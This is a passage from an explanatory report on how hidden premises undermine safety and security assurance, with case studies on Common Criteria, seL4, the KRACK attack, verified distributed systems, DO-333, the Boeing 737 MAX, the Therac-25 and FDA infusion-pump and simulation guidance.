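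Certificates also go out of date, because each covers a fixed version. On May 6, 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page carried a warning about a vulnerability in a certified version of Citrix NetScaler, which manages network traffic. The Centre advised users to install a newer version but noted that it had not been certified. A customer who must use certified software then has to choose between keeping the vulnerable version and installing an uncertified one.

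### Reading the standard as an argument

Graydon and Kelly asked whether a certificate would justify confidence even if everyone followed the rules. They treated the standard as an argument that a product "correctly implements countermeasures sufficient to minimise risk to assets". They matched each piece of evidence the standard demands to a smaller claim it supports, and drew the result in the Goal Structuring Notation. Graydon then checked the diagram piece by piece for vague terms, hidden assumptions, fallacies and missing evidence that a developer could reasonably supply.

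He found 173 issues. The researchers then went back to the text of the standard and discarded 52 that came from their own diagram. Of the 121 that remained, 60 concerned missing or inadequate evidence, 28 concerned misleading or inadequate explanations, and 33 were other problems, mostly vagueness.

Several of the issues concern premises. The evaluator must confirm that a Security Target describes its assumptions, but not that the description is clear. The vendor must explain why it chose its assurance requirements, but under the evaluation manual, any explanation without obvious inconsistencies is sufficient. At EAL6 and EAL7, the developer must build a formal model of the security policy, but the standard requires no evidence that the model captures the requirements correctly. EAL7 also requires a formal proof about the design, but a computer does not have to check the proof, and no one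 has to show that the proof tools are fit for use.

The count of 121 doesn't measure how bad the standard is. One analyst, who was not a security specialist, did the work over several weeks, and the researchers acknowledge that they know of no objective way to rank the issues. They also left out the rules for evaluating protection profiles and the separate evaluation manual, which settles some vague points. The individual gaps are still easy to verify by reading the standard.

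### seL4's hardware, assembly and boot code

The seL4 microkernel has a far stronger proof than EAL7 demands. A computer has checked that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. For some processors, the developers have extended the result to the compiled program, so they need not trust the compiler there. They still make assumptions about the layers beneath the C code and about what happens before it starts running.

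The proof works like the one for the pump's dose limit. The developers define an invariant, I, which is a long list of conditions that every state of the kernel should satisfy. One condition is that the kernel's records of who may use which memory are consistent. The developers prove that if a state s satisfies I and the kernel moves from s to s′, then s′ also satisfies I. So if the initial state s₀ satisfies I, every later state does too.

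The unproved boot code produces the initial state s₀ by loading the kernel into memory and setting up its first records. If an error there gave two programs control of the same piece of kernel memory, the invariant I would be false from the beginning, and proving that each step preserves it would give users no protection.

The proof assumes that the assembly code is correct. This code mostly handles entry to and exit from the kernel and direct access to hardware. When a program calls the kernel, the code must save the processor's registers and restore them afterwards. A mistake in one line could expose one program's data to another. The developers rely on review and testing to catch such mistakes.

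The hardware premise covers cached data and devices as well as broken chips. Processors keep temporary copies of data and of the tables that translate memory addresses, and the kernel must clear old copies at the right moments. The proof leaves these copies out, which is justified only if the assembly code manages them properly. Devices such as network cards can also write to memory without going through the processor. The developers assume that such devices are switched off, that the software controlling them is trustworthy, or that other hardware confines them.

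seL4's proof that secrets do not leak does not cover timing. In January 2018, researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that use timing differences inside ordinary processors to read data that should be out of reach. The attacks do not contradict the theorem, but a customer who had skipped the list of premises might have expected the proof to rule them out.

An assessor can make good use of a list this specific. The boot and assembly code is only about 1,500 lines, few enough for an expert to read closely, and a customer can see from the hardware premises which devices to restrict. In the Windows case, by contrast, SAIC had nothing it could inspect to check the premise that "administrators are not hostile".

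### How KRACK got around a proof

WPA2 is a security protocol for Wi-Fi. When a laptop joins a WPA2 network, it and the access point exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake, to show that both know the password and to agree on a new key for encrypting traffic. In 2005, *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, by Changhua He and colleagues, proved that the handshake keeps the key secret and that each side is communicating with the intended device.

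Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens described the KRACK attack in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*. It exploits how the protocol handles a lost message. After receiving the third message, the laptop sends the fourth and installs the key, which sets the packet counter to its starting value. If the fourth message never arrives, the access point resends the third, and the laptop installs the same key again and resets the counter. An attacker positioned between the two devices can cause this by blocking the fourth message.

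The counter matters because the laptop combines it with the key to generate a stream of random-looking bits for each packet, and adds that stream to the data with the exclusive-or operation, ⊕. Two packets with the same key and the same counter value get the same stream k. If their contents are p₁ and p₂, the attacker sees c₁ = p₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = p₂ ⊕ k. Combining them cancels the stream:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂.

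An attacker who can guess p₁, perhaps because it is a standard network message, can compute p₂ without ever learning the key.

Vanhoef and Piessens stressed that their attack does not violate the properties proved in 2005. The key stays secret and both parties are who they claim to be. The model did not cover when a device installs the key, so it did not rule out a second installation. The other premises held, including the usual assumption that the cipher is hard to break.

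Nobody had a commercial reason to leave key installation out. Academics wrote the 2005 proof, and they modelled the part of the protocol that such proofs normally cover. A regulator that looked only for self-serving premises would have missed this omission. It would have needed to ask what the device does with the key after the handshake, and whether the proof covers that.

Vendors fixed the flaw by changing their software so that a repeated third message no longer resets the counter. After the attack exposed what the old model left out, Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* in 2020, with a more detailed model that includes key installation and the counters. They proved that, in that model, the patched protocol resists key reinstallation.

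### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, reports a systematic search for false premises. A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay consistent even when some of them crash or messages get lost. The researchers read and tested the code of three systems with formal proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, to find bugs, concentrating on what the proofs took for granted.

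"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs in three such systems. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in specifications, and two were in the tools that run or support the verification. The study found none in the proved protocols, although protocol bugs turn up in comparable systems without proofs.

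The false premises were ordinary. Chapar's connecting code did not handle packets that the network delivered twice, which could make the stored data inconsistent. Verdi could lose data if a server crashed while replacing a saved copy of its state. IronFleet's specification did not require a request that a client sends repeatedly to take effect only once, so the proof would not have ruled out a version that executed it twice.

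The three systems were research prototypes, and this type of search can't show how many bugs remain, but the results suggest where an assessor should spend time. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit to test the boundary between proved and unproved parts, and it could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Testing every premise equally would have been much slower, and retesting the proved protocols would probably have found nothing.

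### Justifying assumptions under DO-333

Aviation regulators accept formal proofs as part of the evidence for certifying aircraft software, under rules that directly address the proofs' premises. The main standard is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011 along with DO-333, a supplement on formal methods. Developers may use formal analysis to meet some objectives that would otherwise require reviews or tests.

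DO-333 sets three conditions for any formal method. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning. The developer must justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The developer must also describe and justify every assumption of the analysis. DO-333's examples include assumptions about the target computer and the range of input data.

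The last condition goes beyond the Common Criteria, where a vendor only has to state its assumptions. Suppose a developer proves that a calculation never overflows if the altitude it receives is between −1,000 and 60,000 feet. Under DO-333, the developer has to explain why no other value can arrive. It might point to a line of code that rejects values outside the range, which an assessor can check, or to the sensor's specification, which raises the question of what the sensor transmits when it fails.

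The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows why developers' premises should be questioned. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. The engineers had left this conversion unprotected because they thought the value would always stay well below the limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, the conversion failed, and the rocket broke up less than a minute into its flight. The official inquiry found that the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the software's specification, so the engineers' premise was still based on Ariane 4.

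DO-333 also requires evidence that the formal requirements match those written in ordinary language, which addresses one of the gaps that Graydon and Kelly found in the Common Criteria. Even with a proof, the developer must still run tests on the real computer, because a proof about a mathematical model of a processor can't show that the processor behaves like the model. If Fonseca and colleagues' results carry over to aircraft, those tests cover the place where most remaining bugs are likely to be.

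The supplement doesn't set how strong a justification has to be. The developer proposes its methods in a plan, and the aviation authority or its delegates decide whether the reasons are good enough. A weak justification can therefore pass if the reviewer lacks time or expertise. The supplement also covers only the software. Assumptions about pilots enter earlier, in the safety assessment of the whole aircraft, and reach the software team as finished requirements. A developer can justify every premise of its formal analysis under DO-333 and prove that the software meets a requirement, even if that requirement is based on a mistaken idea of what the crew will do.

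## Aircraft software: assumed pilot reactions in the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX wrongly assumed that pilots would react immediately and correctly if the flight controls moved by themselves. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, allowed this assumption. Boeing applied it to several systems, including the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the crew. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a false sensor reading had activated MCAS.

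### Why Boeing added MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to pitch the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). The MCAS software countered this by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

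MCAS activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A high reading from either of the two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with their electric trim switches, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

### From a flight-test guide to a "major" hazard

Boeing's safety proof for these controls was a system safety assessment, which is a structured argument rather than a formal proof. It requires failures with worse effects to be rarer. The Federal Register (2024) gives the limits from a version of the guidance that some manufacturers use. A catastrophic failure, which could destroy the aircraft, may happen at most once in a billion flight hours, a hazardous failure once in ten million, and a major failure once in 100,000.

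How bad an unwanted MCAS movement would be depended on what the pilots did next. Boeing told the NTSB that it had used four assumptions:

- Pilots readily recognize an uncommanded movement and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a specific procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot acts immediately to relieve heavy control forces, either by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
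- The crew follows the procedures it has memorized in training.

Boeing made these assumptions for all its models. The assumption about immediate action came almost word for word from the FAA's flight test guide.

If pilots reacted this well, an unwanted MCAS movement would add to their work but not make them lose control. Boeing therefore classed it as "major" in normal flight, and had to show only that the systems behind MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, reports that, as a result, MCAS neither compared its sensors with each other nor had its power limited enough to contain a failure. The panel also found that Boeing's own instructions called for designing hazards out, or adding warnings, before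 relying on pilots.

The classification depended heavily on the pilots. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor fault sets off MCAS once in 100,000 hours, the highest rate allowed for a major hazard. If one crew in ten fails to recover, there is on average one crash every million hours, a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The crash rate would stay within that limit only if no more than one crew in 10,000 failed to recover.

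Boeing also classed one MCAS failure as hazardous, which carried a stricter limit of 1 in 10 million. It met that limit with the help of another premise, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of flight conditions. The assessment multiplied the chance of a system failure by this figure, so a system failure rate of 1 in 10,000 was enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests and was not meant for this calculation.

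### Four seconds to react

Under FAA guidance, test pilots wait before they recover from a malfunction, often one second to recognize it and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to have turned this into a design assumption that any pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which a pilot should easily overcome. On the two accident flights, the first MCAS movements lasted ten and nine seconds, which at the same rate is about 2.7 and 2.4 degrees.

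The panel found no studies to support the four-second assumption. The three-second reaction time dates back decades, to when crews constantly watched the autopilot. A test pilot also knows which malfunction is coming, unlike an airline pilot on a routine flight, who expects none. Yet manufacturers had to justify their recognition time only if they assumed less than one second, so a company that used the standard figure needed no evidence for it.

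Reaction times vary widely across studies. In *Human Factors Information and Processes*, Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) reviewed the literature for the FAA at the Volpe Center, a US government transportation research institute. The table shows some of the figures they collected.

| Situation | Time to respond |
|---|---|
| Collision warning, after 40 seconds' notice of the other aircraft | Under 2 seconds |
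| Collision warning in an earlier simulator study | 1 to 7 seconds |
| Alert that requires immediate action | 8 to 11 seconds |
| Automation unexpectedly levels the aircraft during a descent | 18 seconds on average, among the 7 of 16 pilots who assessed it correctly |
| Bird strike that disables both engines | 35 seconds (the NTSB's working figure for the 2009 Hudson River ditching) |

Cardosi and colleagues warn against applying such numbers to other situations. Reaction times depend on the task, the pilot's training and experience, fatigue, workload and the airline's culture, and unusual events take longer to diagnose. Simulator results are a best case. They conclude that no valid method or data source can reliably predict what pilots will do in actual operations, and that it is misguided to give pilots an error rate as if they were mechanical parts. The earlier calculation can therefore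 show only how reliable pilots would have to be.

This also makes it hard for the FAA to follow the Joint Authorities Technical Review's recommendation that it establish appropriate reaction times from scientific studies. It would be more practical to follow the companion recommendation that manufacturers justify the reaction times they assume for each failure, taking into account everything else happening in the cockpit.

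### A simulator test without the sensor failure

Boeing tested its assumptions about pilots in an engineering simulator by moving the stabilizer at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and felt the control column getting heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing how pilots responded to an unwanted MCAS movement, whatever its cause.

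But the cause of the failure changes what the pilots face. A falsely high angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the wing is about to stall. It makes the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagree, which triggers further alerts. Boeing's test reproduced none of this because it moved the stabilizer directly. Pilots in the test had one problem to solve, but Boeing used the results to classify a failure that would give them several at once.

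Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review who tried Boeing's engineering simulator also found that its manual trim wheel did not reproduce the forces a pilot would feel in the aircraft. Pilots have to turn this wheel by hand when the electric trim is off, and it gets harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster and further out of trim.

### What the flight recorders showed

A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft with the same fault on the flight before the accident. Its left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the captain's stick shaker ran for the whole flight. After MCAS pushed the nose down several times, the captain used the cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim. He turned the trim back on, the problem returned, and he switched it off again. The crew flew on with manual trim and landed safely.

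On the next flight, MCAS first moved the stabilizer for ten seconds, and the pilots countered it with their trim switches. They then extended the flaps, which prevents MCAS from operating, and retracted them almost two minutes later. MCAS then activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each movement, but only partly in the last few cases, and the aircraft crashed.

On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. The captain only partly countered the first MCAS movement. After the second, the crew apparently used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim and the pilots had to keep pulling back to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the recorder showed two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the electric trim was back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the nose went down.

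The NTSB concluded that the pilots' responses on all three flights did not match the assumptions behind Boeing's hazard classifications. The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight showed that recovery was possible by using the cutout switches, but they did so only after MCAS had activated several times.

The NTSB said in a statement about its recommendations that it had not analyzed the pilots' actions and had left that to the accident investigations. The NTSB and the Joint Authorities Technical Review both relied on preliminary accident reports. Their criticism of the assumptions holds even if some of the pilots made mistakes, because the safety assessment assumed that pilots would not make them.

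Boeing also assumed that 737 MAX pilots would have experience on the previous 737. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found this assumption unwarranted. Air Canada, for example, had bought the MAX as its first 737 model, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had started directly on the MAX.

### A new MCAS with an old assessment

Boeing originally intended MCAS for certain high-speed maneuvers. Flight tests showed unacceptable behavior near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to those conditions. Pilots tried the change in a simulator, and Boeing left the system's hazard classification unchanged.

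According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the written safety assessment was not updated after Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing had reasoned that the assessment needed no update because high speed was the critical case.

Boeing also concluded that repeated MCAS activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would re-trim the aircraft after each. It relied on the same assumption about pilots to judge how severe a single activation was.

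Another of Boeing's analyses covered failures of the angle-of-attack sensors, but only the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. That combination was already catastrophic before Boeing added MCAS, so Boeing did not revise the analysis. The analysis therefore did not cover how MCAS would respond to a single false reading, which occurred on both accident flights.

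Boeing recorded its assumptions in internal coordination sheets, separate from the database it used to track requirements. The panel saw no obvious step for checking whether the assumptions still held as the design changed. The draft pilot manual described MCAS, but the final version did not, and the FAA board that assesses training needs was not fully aware of what the system did.

### The FAA's share of the fault

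The FAA wrote the guidance that allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond immediately. The NTSB found that this guidance gave manufacturers no clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once. The FAA had also been warned in 2002, when its joint study with industry reported that methods for predicting and checking pilots' responses to failures needed improvement.

The guidance was only a partial excuse for Boeing. It let manufacturers assume that crews would respond correctly, partly on the basis that the manufacturers had designed their systems and warnings to minimize crew errors. Boeing had weak grounds for claiming this because it had not examined how all the alerts from a false sensor reading would affect the crew.

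The FAA lets some manufacturers' employees approve certification documents on its behalf. About 1,500 people did this work at Boeing, overseen by an FAA office with 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. The FAA first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review and later delegated that review to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

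The FAA also had poor information about MCAS. Boeing scattered its description of the system across several documents, and the hazard assessment arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design. The FAA received only a summary, which left out important assumptions that Boeing kept in its internal sheets. The panel believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design, but reviewers could not have challenged assumptions they did not know about.

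### Progress on the NTSB's recommendations

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, five of which concern assumptions about pilots:

- A-19-10: require Boeing to reconsider the 737 MAX assessments that assumed immediate and appropriate pilot action, taking into account every alert the pilots might face, and to improve the design, procedures or training where needed.
- A-19-11: require the same for all other large US-certified aircraft.
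- A-19-12: notify foreign regulators of the problem.
- A-19-13: develop robust methods for checking assumptions about how pilots recognize and respond to failures.
- A-19-14: write those methods into regulations and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that existing guidance permits.

Before the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in the United States in November 2020, Boeing modified MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high reading. These changes made the aircraft less dependent on the pilots' reactions, so nobody had to determine how quickly pilots actually respond.

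The general methods have taken longer. An advisory committee recommended, among other things, that the FAA test systems against several kinds of failure and the skills expected of crews. The FAA (2022) replied that it would evaluate its regulations, policy and standards. In February 2024, more than four years after the NTSB's request, Cardosi and colleagues were still proposing research on how the FAA could assess manufacturers' assumptions about pilots' response times. They suggested compiling pilot performance data, partly from anonymized safety reports. A-19-13 therefore appears to have been unmet at that point, and A-19-14 depends on it.

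In August 2024, the FAA amended its rules on system safety assessments, and it has since replaced the 1988 circular that explained them. It has been slower to update its guidance on cockpit alerts. When an advisory committee called that guidance "woefully out of date", the FAA (2024) agreed and said that research would inform an update.

Congress also required operational evaluations to include airline pilots with varying levels of experience, including some from foreign airlines. The FAA evaluators Cardosi and colleagues interviewed welcomed airline pilots, but several worried that foreign pilots would make results harder to interpret because the FAA does not control their training. This is a real difficulty, but Boeing's assumption had to hold for foreign pilots too, and foreign airlines operated both aircraft that crashed.

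### A duty to disclose changed assumptions

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. One provision, 49 U.S.C. 44704(e), directs the FAA to make manufacturers of large passenger aircraft submit safety-critical information to the agency itself, even where it has delegated certification work. This information covers systems that change the flight path without a command from the crew, hazardous or catastrophic failures, and handling problems that the manufacturer needs software to fix. Manufacturers must also submit the related safety assessments and disclose any later discovery, or change to a design or analysis, that would "materially alter" what they submitted.

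The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, Notice N 8110.120, took effect on March 24, 2026. It defines a material alteration to include anything that could affect or negate "a certification assumption", and gives design, human factors and training as examples. Under this definition, Boeing should have disclosed the extension of MCAS to low speeds if it could have affected the assumption that pilots would recognize and counter a failure.

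The definition leaves a gap because the duty to update applies mainly when something changes. A manufacturer that starts with a bad assumption and never re-examines it may have nothing new to report, although the FAA could still find the assumption in the original safety assessment.

For systems that act without a command, the notice focuses on those whose failure or erroneous activation would be hazardous or catastrophic. This creates another gap, because a manufacturer that assumes pilots will react perfectly might class such a failure as major and leave the system out of that category. MCAS would probably have come under the act anyway, because Boeing needed it to meet the FAA's handling requirements.

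The notice is also only interim policy, and by its own terms it does not have the force of law. It is the third version since November 2023 and expires on March 24, 2027. The FAA proposed a binding disclosure rule in January 2024 but was still working on it in March 2026. In April 2026, the US Department of Transportation issued a rule that will make it harder for the FAA to impose new mandates, according to *Regulatory Alert* (2026) from AAAE, an association of airport executives. However, the disclosure rule has a stronger basis than most because Congress ordered the FAA to require this information.

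## Medical devices: asserted failure rates and simulated patients

Boeing could trace its assumption about pilots to an FAA guide, but Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which made the Therac-25 radiation machine, gave no source for two crucial failure rates in its 1983 safety analysis. Medical device makers still choose many of the premises in their safety proofs, including how much risk is acceptable. But reviewers now have better ways to question them, especially when a developer relies on a computer simulation.

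### The Therac-25's missing software errors

Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the machine's history from lawsuits and government records. AECL's analysis was a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a dangerous event and works back to the failures that could cause it, with a probability for each. It rested on three assumptions:

- Extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and the analysis left out any that remained.
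- Software does not degrade through wear, fatigue or copying.
- Computer errors come from faulty hardware or from random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise.

The second assumption is true but not reassuring, because a faulty program will repeat its mistake whenever the same conditions arise. The other two assumptions excluded programming mistakes from the analysis. AECL then put the probability of "Computer selects wrong energy" at 10⁻¹¹ and of "Computer selects wrong mode" at 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either number. Leveson and Turner infer that the figures covered only hardware failures, although a reader of the diagram would naturally take them to cover every cause.

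AECL's testing could not have supported such numbers. Its quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then clarified under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if nothing had gone wrong in that time, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit on the failure rate of only about one in 900 hours.

Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25s, and six patients received massive overdoses of radiation from them between June 1985 and January 1987. After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked the manufacturer, AECL, whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it to a safe concentration. AECL's engineers said it could not.

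The second overdose was in Hamilton, Ontario. AECL suspected a switch that reported the position of the machine's turntable, which holds the flattener and other equipment. It could not reproduce the fault, but it redesigned the switch mechanism and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns that December, the hospital's staff did not believe the machine had overdosed her, partly because of this unsupported figure.

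In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the entry and started the treatment. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose that was too low, so she pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did when the machine paused. The patient should have received a radiation dose of 180 rads. Simulations later suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and he died five months after the treatment.

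Three weeks after that accident, a second patient in Tyler received an overdose and died within a month. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the error, and found that it depended on how fast she edited the prescription. AECL's engineers could reproduce it only after he told them to type quickly.

The older Therac-20 had the same bug. At the University of Chicago, new students made unusual edits that kept blowing the machine's fuses, but nobody was hurt because separate hardware circuits stopped the beam even when the software was wrong.

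*Safety analysis of the Therac-25* describes a new safety analysis that AECL finished in 1988. AECL assigned every type of software failure a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, based on the machine's record. If the 1983 figures were also hourly, that is ten million times the old rate for selecting the wrong energy. A single rate is still hard to defend, because different types of failure are unlikely to have the same probability. AECL acknowledged that the results depended on the rate it chose.

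The rest of the new analysis was more cautious: where software started a failure, AECL gave it no credit for limiting the damage. AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code. The consultant found no faulty paths in the parts that spread the beam and select its energy, but could not reach high confidence in them. AECL therefore added interlocks that work independently of the computer. Three decades later, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that when manufacturers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

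### Acceptable risk under ISO 14971

A manufacturer would now usually do this analysis under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The standard defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the risk from each, compares it with criteria for acceptable risk, and reduces it where necessary. It then judges the device's overall remaining risk and keeps collecting information after sales begin.

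ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the levels. Management needs a policy for choosing the criteria that takes account of regulations, relevant standards, the state of the art and the concerns of those affected. The manufacturer records the criteria in its plan for the device, including criteria for risks whose probability it cannot estimate.

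Suppose a pump is set to ten times the intended dose in 1 in 1,000 infusions, and the manufacturer assumes that nurses notice in time in 99% of cases. The estimated risk of serious harm is then 1 in 100,000 infusions. The manufacturer can sell the pump unchanged if it sets the limit for acceptable risk at 1 in 50,000, but has to improve it if the limit is 1 in 200,000. If nurses notice only 90% of the time, the risk is 1 in 10,000, which exceeds both limits. The manufacturer has chosen both the limit and the rate at which nurses notice errors, and the second premise is much like Boeing's assumption about pilots.

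The standard sets no numerical limit that a reviewer could use to reject the manufacturer's, but the reviewer can compare the manufacturer's limit with what similar devices achieve and ask whether it was set before the results were known. The probability estimates are easier to challenge because they are factual claims. Hospital records, for example, might show that nurses miss far more than 1% of such errors. A reviewer can also object to the choice of safeguards. ISO 14971 ranks safer design first, protective measures such as alarms second, and warnings and training last, so a manufacturer should not rely on the nurse to catch errors if it could reasonably have limited the dose by design.

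European Union law goes further by requiring manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefits and risks. A device can therefore meet its manufacturer's criteria and still not meet this legal requirement.

A companion standard, IEC 62304, gives manufacturers little reason to invent a tiny failure rate for software. When they classify software by the harm it could cause, they must assume that it will fail. They can lower the class by pointing to safeguards outside the software, such as a hardware interlock. AECL could have cited protective circuits like the Therac-20's for this purpose, but not its figure of 10⁻¹¹.

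### Safety cases for infusion pumps

Between 2005 and 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 adverse event reports about infusion pumps, and manufacturers recalled 87 models over safety concerns, according to *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing*. Manufacturers sometimes gave the cause of a problem as "unknown", but later analyses traced many of these cases to correctable design faults.

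Most pumps reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), a request for permission to collect new information, explains that manufacturers usually analyze how a change affects one part of a device. A safety case for the whole pump should also show its effect on the rest of the device. The FDA therefore proposed safety cases for pumps in April 2010 and issued final guidance in December 2014.

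Manufacturers do not have to follow the guidance and may use another approach that satisfies the law. A safety case should trace each hazardous situation to at least one safeguard and show that the manufacturer has tested that safeguard in the final design. It should also contain a separate argument that the list of hazards is complete. In the SCSC example described earlier, the developer could instead assume that the list is complete and record the assumption in an oval marked A.

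FDA also expects manufacturers to consider predictable misuse, failures with a common cause, and complaints about similar pumps. One of its examples is a user who accidentally disconnects the pump from its power supply. The proof in Meira-Góes and colleagues' pump model assumes that nobody unplugs the pump during treatment. A developer could not satisfy the agency with a proof like that unless the developer also addressed what happens when somebody does.

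The Gray Sheet's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010) reported the FDA's view that manufacturers' early safety cases had not been particularly successful. The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says* reported that Richard Chapman, who led the branch that reviewed pumps, also said that preparing the cases was slowing submissions.

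Manufacturers and the FDA disagreed about how much work a safety case takes. The FDA estimated 112 hours. One commenter estimated 560 hours for an experienced team, or ten hours for each of the 56 hazards in the draft guidance. Another informally surveyed manufacturers and got an average of almost 13 person-months, with a maximum of 36. Part of the gap arose because the FDA counted only work beyond what its rules already required, which excluded tasks such as identifying hazards.

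FDA tried safety cases on 30 submissions between April 2010 and August 2012. *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports that manufacturers took longer to answer FDA's questions, but that FDA cleared more pumps, manufacturers withdrew fewer submissions, and FDA's review time did not change significantly. This suggests that safety cases made reviews more productive. The reported results do not include injuries, so they don't show that the pumps were safer.

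Later evidence on safety is mixed. Starting in November 2011, the FDA inspected all 20 registered pump manufacturers, and its findings improved over time. But pumps accounted for 10 of 32 FDA medical device recalls in 2020, according to *Sustained Reduction in Intravenous Pump Turnaround Time Using Lean Methodology*. Hospitals keep pumps for years, so some of those recalls may have involved models designed before the guidance. Nobody knows how many recalls there would have been without the guidance.

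Hospitals usually cannot check the premises. The FDA treats a safety case under the same confidentiality rules as the rest of a 510(k) submission, and these rules protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A hospital might know that its nurses often work around a pump's dose limits but have no way to find out that the safety case assumes they don't.

### Judging a simulation

Device makers increasingly use simulations alongside or instead of physical tests, which adds a world model to the premises. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends a way to decide how much evidence such a model needs. The guidance covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms and builds on ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan explained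 the steps in a webinar of the same name (Pathmanathan, 2024).

A hypothetical pump helps a failing heart circulate blood. If the blood flows past the pump's blades too violently, shear stress (the force of layers of fluid sliding past one another) can burst red blood cells, which is called hemolysis. The developer wants to show with a flow simulation that this will not happen.

The first step is to state the question of interest, which should be about the device and not the model. A good question is whether the shear stress at the pump's highest setting, 6 liters a minute, stays below an invented safety threshold of 200 pascals. "Is the pump safe?" is too broad.

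The next step is to define the context of use, meaning what the developer simulates and how it will use the results to answer the question. Here the simulation predicts the highest shear stress in the pump at flows of 3 to 6 liters a minute. The developer will combine this prediction with a few laboratory tests that circulate blood through prototypes.

The developer then assesses the model risk, which is the possibility that the simulation leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. Model risk has two parts, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the simulation compared with other evidence. It is moderate here because the blood tests could reveal a problem that the simulation missed, but it would be high if the simulation were the only evidence. Decision consequence is how bad a wrong answer would be. It is high here because severe hemolysis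 can damage the kidneys or kill. Adding blood tests lowers the influence but not the consequence, which, according to *Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves*, does not depend on how the developer uses the model.

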